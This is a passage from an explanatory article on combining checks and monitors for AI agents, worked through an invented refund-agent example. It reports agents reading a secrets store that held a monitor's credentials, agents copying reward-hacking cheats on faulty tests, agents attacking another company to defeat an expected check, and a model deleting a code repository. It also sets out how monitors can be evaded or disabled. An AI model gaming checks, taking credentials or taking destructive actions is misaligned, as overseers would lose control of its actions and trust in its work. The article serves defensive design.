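On 19 July, less than three hours after OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised its alert, some agents read a store of secrets that included the tool's credentials.

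A company can remove an agent's access to the checks on its work without knowing what the agent would do with that access. If a refund agent can change its monitor's threshold, it can disable the monitor by accident or on purpose. The credential for changing a check should belong to a person or system that the agent can't instruct, and an alert should go out whenever a check stops reporting.

### When one accepted cheat produces many more

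The shared causes so far have been in the checks, but agents' failures can also come in clusters, which makes a miss more damaging. Suppose a company's refund agents share notes on completed tickets, and its checks miss 5% of bad refunds. If the agents make 20 unrelated bad refunds in a month, about one gets through. But if the missed refund then appears in the notes as an accepted example and 30 agents copy it, the checks will probably miss most of the copies too.

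In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School measured this kind of copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed the agent to stop and explain the problem instead. In most experiments, agents could also read their teammates' earlier work.

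| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Team record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Team record contained a cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, and nearly always rejected it | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The reviewer's result is the most troubling for anyone who relies on checks. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A company that looked only at the reviewer's miss rate would think it had the problem under control.

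A faulty check can also start the cheating. In one experiment, 68 agents worked alone and had seen no example of cheating to copy, but 30 of them cheated after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Agents often said they cheated because the system would accept the code, and the experiments that changed only the label support that explanation.

Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 82% of agents cheated if the record labelled the cheat "accepted", compared with 20% if it had no label. This is a good reason to finish checking a refund before other agents can read about it.

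Starting a new session may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. For refunds, this suggests starting a new session for each ticket and leaving rejected work out of the shared record, though Vaid didn't test whether removing a rejected cheat stops agents from copying it.

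The size of the effect will vary. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where its record contained an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem, and in most of the experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that copying also happens when nothing is planted. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

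Copying also makes a clean audit go out of date sooner, because if agents copy one bad refund that was accepted, the rate of bad refunds could change within days. When an auditor finds a bad refund, the next step should be to search every agent's recent work for copies, including work that has already passed the checks.

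## Combining the checks: order, decision rule and cost

A company that uses several checks has to decide what to do when their results conflict. The rule it chooses can matter more than a moderate improvement in any one check, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 refunds a day, and 20 of them are bad. Check A is a program that compares each refund with the policy and the ledger. It misses 40% of bad refunds and flags 0.1% of good ones. Check B is a model that reads the ticket. It misses 17% and flags 0.4%, the rates Anthropic measured for its auto mode classifier.

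### What each rule lets through

| Rule | Bad refunds paid per day, if errors are independent | At an error correlation of 0.4 | Good refunds stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check A alone | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Check B alone | 3.4 | 3.4 | 40 |
| Stop if either flags | 1.4 | 2.8 | 50 |
| Stop only if both flag | 10 | 8.6 | Almost none |

If a flag from either check stops a refund, a bad refund gets paid only when both checks miss it, so the joint miss formula applies. If both checks must flag a refund to stop it, a bad refund gets paid whenever either check misses it, so the company pays more bad refunds than it would with check A alone.

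"Almost none" also assumes that the checks raise false alarms independently. Suppose instead that both tend to flag the same good refunds, such as those to customers with two accounts. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.4, requiring both flags would stop about eight good refunds a day and have hardly any advantage over check A alone.

Requiring both checks to flag an action before stopping it makes sense when the first check is deliberately oversensitive. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, for example, the second stage can overturn the first stage's flags. Requiring both flags is a poor rule for two ordinary checks. In the refund case, stopping a refund when either check flags it prevents about 8.7 more bad refunds a day than requiring both, if errors are independent, but raises 50 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a bad refund costs the company more than about six false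 alarms do, or about nine if the checks' errors have a correlation of 0.4.

A company can also block a refund when both checks flag it and ask a supervisor when only one does. If errors are independent, the supervisor sees about 59 refunds a day, and nine of them are bad. That is about one in seven rather than one in 500, which gives the supervisor much more reason to read carefully. If the supervisor caught 80% of those nine, about three bad refunds a day would still get through, and most customers whose refunds were stopped by mistake would soon get their money.

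These figures assume one attempt per refund. If the agent can reword a blocked request and try again, and each attempt has an independent 6.8% chance of getting past both checks, the chance that at least one of four attempts gets through is 25%. A block should therefore cover every refund request for that charge, however it is worded, until a person has reviewed the charge.

### When a third check is worth more than a better second one

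Each added check has fewer bad refunds left to catch but nearly as many good ones to flag by mistake. At a correlation of 0.4, check A stops 12 bad refunds and raises 10 false alarms, or less than one false alarm per bad refund stopped. Adding check B stops about five more and raises another 40 false alarms, or about eight per bad refund stopped. If check C flags 0.3% of good refunds and catches half of the 2.8 bad ones that still get through, it stops 1.4 more and raises another 30 false alarms, or about 21 per bad refund stopped.

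To compare check C with an improvement to check B, suppose a bad refund loses the company $480 and a false alarm costs it $10 in staff time and goodwill.

| Change | Further bad refunds stopped per day | New false alarms | Daily gain before running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add check C, which reads new evidence | 1.4 | 30 | About $370 |
| Add check C, which reads the same records as A and B | 0.3 | 30 | A loss of about $160 |
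| Let check B read the payment provider's dispute system | 1.4 | 0 | About $670 |

Check C has to catch about 22% of the bad refunds that A and B miss to make up for its own false alarms. Adding C is worth more than improving B when the remaining bad refunds have a cause that B can't be made to detect, such as a fault in the policy that B applies. The best way to find out whether they do is to read the seeded refunds that got past both A and B.

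### Exact checks first

When either flag stops a refund, the order of the checks affects cost and delay but not which refunds get paid. Exact checks should go first because they are fast, give a precise reason for a refusal and return the same result however persuasive the ticket is. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes this arrangement at Gusto, a payroll software company. Gusto sends its agents' tool traffic through a proxy that restricts their permissions and inspects prompts before auto mode evaluates an action.

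Running check A first saves little on model costs, because it flags only 22 refunds a day and check B still has to read the other 9,978. A company saves much more with rules that clear an action without further review, but if such a rule is wrong, no later check will see that kind of action. When a user turns on auto mode, Anthropic suspends any earlier permission that would let the agent run arbitrary code. If those permissions stayed active, the classifier would never see the commands that could do the most damage. Similarly, if a company automatically cleared every refund under $20, a fraudster could avoid the later checks by requesting $19.

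Whether an action should wait for a verdict depends mainly on whether the company can undo it. Claude Code's classifier skips edits inside the user's project because the user can review them through version control. A refund agent could likewise add a note to a ticket immediately and have it checked later, but a payment or an email to a customer should wait. The company can also make payments cancellable for a while, for example by sending approved refunds to the payment provider once an hour. Slower checks then have time to finish, and the company can stop a bad refund by deleting it from the queue.

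### When a check is down, and who may overrule it

Suppose check B stops working for an hour, during which about 417 refunds arrive. If the company pays them on check A's verdict alone, it can expect about 0.2 more bad refunds than usual. If it holds them all, 417 customers wait. Paying seems the better choice unless a fraudster learns to cause the outage or wait for one. A reasonable compromise is to pay small refunds up to a fixed total and queue the rest. Anthropic chose the stricter option for unattended auto mode sessions, which end after repeated refusals because there is no person to ask.

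A check can also fail without anyone noticing. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, describes a Boeing 737 rudder control with a main slide and a spare. The US regulator objected that the spare could fail unnoticed because it was so rarely used, leaving the aircraft one fault away from disaster. Check B normally flags about 56 refunds a day, so a day with no flags should raise an alarm. But a gate that blocks something only once a month needs regular test cases to show that it still works.

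The software that collects the verdicts and releases the money should get the most careful testing, because a fault there can defeat every check at once. It should treat a missing or garbled verdict as a flag. Downer reports that a Boeing 777 pitched upwards near Perth in 2005 after a sensor failed. The designers had assumed that a failed sensor would output zero volts, but this one output a high voltage and the computer handled it wrongly. A refund system would make an equivalent mistake if it read an empty reply from a crashed model as "no objection".

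Staff need a way to overrule the checks, because 50 of the roughly 69 refunds stopped each day are stopped by mistake. Staff who overrule every stop will therefore usually be right, which could teach them to do it without reviewing the case. Each override should cover one charge and one amount, and give a reason. It should come from someone whose performance isn't measured by closed tickets, and never from the agent.

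Large overrides might need approval from two people, though both can be coerced. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a Northern Ireland bank whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004, thieves kidnapped both managers' families and left with £26 million.

Overrides also have to be quick. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, argues that the most dedicated workers will defeat any safeguard that keeps them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door. A support worker who can't release a legitimate refund may issue store credit instead, which none of the refund checks cover.

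### Separating what the checks know

A second model adds little independence if it reads the same records as the first. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance computers, one as a backup, on its first flight in 1996. Both shut down within milliseconds of each other because a number became too large for them to handle. Downer uses the case to explain why duplicates fail together.

| What to separate | Refund example | What it protects against |
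|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Check A reads the ledger; check B reads the ticket and the provider's dispute list | A wrong or missing record |
| Information | Check B sees neither the agent's explanation nor check A's verdict | One persuasive but false account |
| Owners | The payments team writes A's rules; the fraud team writes B's instructions | One team's misreading of the policy |
| Permissions | Each check has its own read-only credential | An agent or attacker that obtains one credential |

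Engineers call the use of different inputs functional diversity. For example, an aircraft may measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Downer points out that even these inputs can be related, because the same storm may disturb several instruments. Similarly, two refund checks that read different databases are less independent if one database copies the other every night.

Separate owners matter because the same people can repeat a mistake across parts that have no physical link. All three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 failed after the same maintenance staff refitted their oil lines without the necessary seals. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

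Anthropic's auto mode hides tool results from its classifier. A separate probe scans those results for hidden instructions before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds any. To succeed, an attacker's text must get past the probe and then make the agent propose an action that the classifier, which can't see that text, will allow. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than defeating either layer alone. That is plausible, but the company hasn't published how often both layers miss the same attack.

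### An organisation of agents

In February 2026, Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, proposed building whole systems of agents this way. Human institutions don't assume that every employee is reliable. They divide duties and restrict information so that one person can catch another's mistakes. Waites built a document-writing system on that principle, with three main roles:

- The Composer writes a draft from a set of source documents.
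- The Corroborator reads the draft and the sources, and rejects the draft if any claim lacks support.
- The Critic reads the draft and the assignment but not the sources, and scores the draft from 0 to 100. It has to judge whether the text makes its case to a reader who hasn't seen the evidence.

A draft passes when the Corroborator accepts it and the Critic scores it at about 85 or higher. If it fails either check, it goes back to the Composer with comments. The software enforces the separation by not giving the Critic the function that lists source documents, so a badly worded prompt can't give it access.

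Waites ran 474 writing tasks, of which 69% finished successfully, at an average of $0.29 each. The Corroborator judged 733 documents and rejected 381 (52%) for containing at least one unsupported claim. In 98 tasks with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first and last drafts.

One task was impossible because it required a literature review but the only source was a list of search results with titles, authors and snippets. The Corroborator rejected the first two drafts, the first for invented themes. The third draft only listed the papers, and the Critic gave it 28. The fourth draft, in which the Composer refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, scored 85. The fifth expanded on the refusal and scored 92.

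The study is good evidence that such a system is practical and cheap, but weak evidence that separating information makes it more reliable. Waites did not compare it with a single agent, or with agents merely told not to look at the sources. Nobody independently measured how often the Corroborator was wrong. The near-even split between accepted and rejected documents, which Waites takes as a sign of real quality control, would also result from tossing a coin. The Critic that gave the higher scores also wrote the comments the Composer was following.

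Waites describes the refusal as neither instructed nor individually incentivised, which seems too strong because the Composer was told not to fabricate and the Critic's score rewarded the refusal. The system was also helping to write the paper about itself at the time and had the theory in its sources, although Waites reports an earlier case without that exposure. All the agents used Claude 4.5 models, and a person supervised the work throughout. Waites acknowledges most of these limits and proposes the missing comparisons.

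The design still suggests a useful arrangement for refunds. One check could compare the agent's stated reason with the payment records. A second, given only the policy, the customer's request and the stated reason, could test whether that reason would justify the payment if true. To pass both checks, the agent would need a reason that was accurate and sufficient.

### The case against adding checks

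The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that safeguards can cause accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argues that warnings and safeguards add complexity, which can create new kinds of accident. The risk is greatest in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly spreads to other parts. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, four failures, one of them in a newly installed safety device, combined at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators could easily have handled any one of the failures alone.

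Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applies a similar argument to proposals made after the September 2001 attacks for more guards at US nuclear sites. He gives three ways extra protection can backfire.

**An added part can bring down the whole system.** Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8%. With four it is 3.9%, because the extra engines increase the risk of an explosion by more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. A check that holds a payment credential adds a similar risk, because an attacker who takes control of the check can use the credential to move money.

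**People rely on other layers.** Sagan calls this social shirking. Before a US Army major shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of a terrorism task force knew that he had been writing to a suspected terrorist. Bunn and Sagan report that each office wrongly thought the other was monitoring his messages. In a refund system, whoever writes the gate's rules may leave one out, expecting the monitor to catch the problem, and the supervisor may approve a payment because it has already passed the gate.

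**People take more risks because the system seems safe.** A company with five checks may raise its agent's limit from $500 to $5,000. People can also dismiss a genuine warning. Before volcanic ash stopped a British Airways 747's engines in 1982, the industry considered the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. A company that has multiplied its miss rates to get "one in a million" might similarly assume that an alarm is faulty.

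### Replies, and some evidence from agents

*How a System Backfires*, by Ghaffarzadegan, tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation of a guard force. Hiring more guards improved security at first. But the site's capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed, so infiltrators could get in more easily, and security fell before it reached the desired level. Shirking made this worse. Taking more risks didn't cause a backfire by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to one. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but its equations assume the effects that Sagan described, so it can't show how large they are at a real site.

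Ghaffarzadegan also reports that Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis, in the same summary, questioned whether extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job. The same question applies to refund checks that each cover a different claim.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept much of Perrow's criticism of redundancy but think he is pessimistic because he treats it as the only remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic control is safe partly because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Similarly, a refund system could pay only to the card used for the original purchase. This would do more than another monitor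 to stop a fraudster with a new account number, and it would make the system simpler.

Sagan doesn't oppose layers in general either. The guide he wrote with Bunn recommends genuine defence in depth and warns managers against relying on any single protection. It cites a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tried, in about five minutes on average. This advice is consistent with his objection if he objects to adding more of the same protection without asking what it could break.

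There is some evidence that added checks can help agents and some that they can cause harm. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, independent review improved results on average. But in one of their tasks, an instruction to verify the work led Qwen3.7-Max to delete a code repository while preparing another test. This removed part of a working deployment, and the model failed a task it had passed without the instruction. In the Hugging Face incident, agents attacked another company largely to defeat a check that they expected but that did not exist.

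It's less clear whether model reviewers, like human ones, check less carefully when they expect another reviewer to follow. A company could find out by telling a reviewer on half of its seeded cases that another reviewer will follow, then comparing the miss rates for the two halves. Until then, there is no downside to leaving any mention of the other checks out of the reviewer's instructions.

### Changes that require a new test

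At least three kinds of change should send the company back to its seeded cases.

A check that helps one model can harm a closely related one. When Zhang and colleagues made agents run and check their work before finishing, DeepSeek V4-Pro solved 8.3 percentage points more of the Terminal-Bench tasks, while DeepSeek V4-Flash solved 10.7 points fewer. One form of independent review added 19.0 points for Qwen3.7-Max but 10.7 for Qwen3.8-Max. Some of this is noise, since there were only about 30 tasks, but a company can't assume that a check will work as well after it upgrades its model. Before letting the new model make payments, the company can run it on copies of recent tickets with payments disabled.

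**New tools or permissions.** Suppose the company gives its agent a tool for issuing store credit. The proof that refunds stay under $2,000 a day is still correct, but the agent can now give away any amount as store credit. The company has to extend the limit to the new tool and plant bad credits as well as bad refunds.

If the specification changes to raise the approval threshold from $250 to $500, the company has to update the gate, the reviewer's instructions and the answer key for the seeded cases together. A $300 refund without approval changes from a bad case to a good one. If the company updates the gate but not the answer key, it will count correct decisions as misses.

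The company should also test any new rule for combining the verdicts, and retest on a schedule even when nothing seems to have changed. Dulac and colleagues argue that defences tend to weaken over time as people adapt to pressure for lower costs and higher output. Somebody might raise a threshold to shorten a queue, a supervisor might share a password before a holiday, or staff might stop running the daily test cases because they keep passing.
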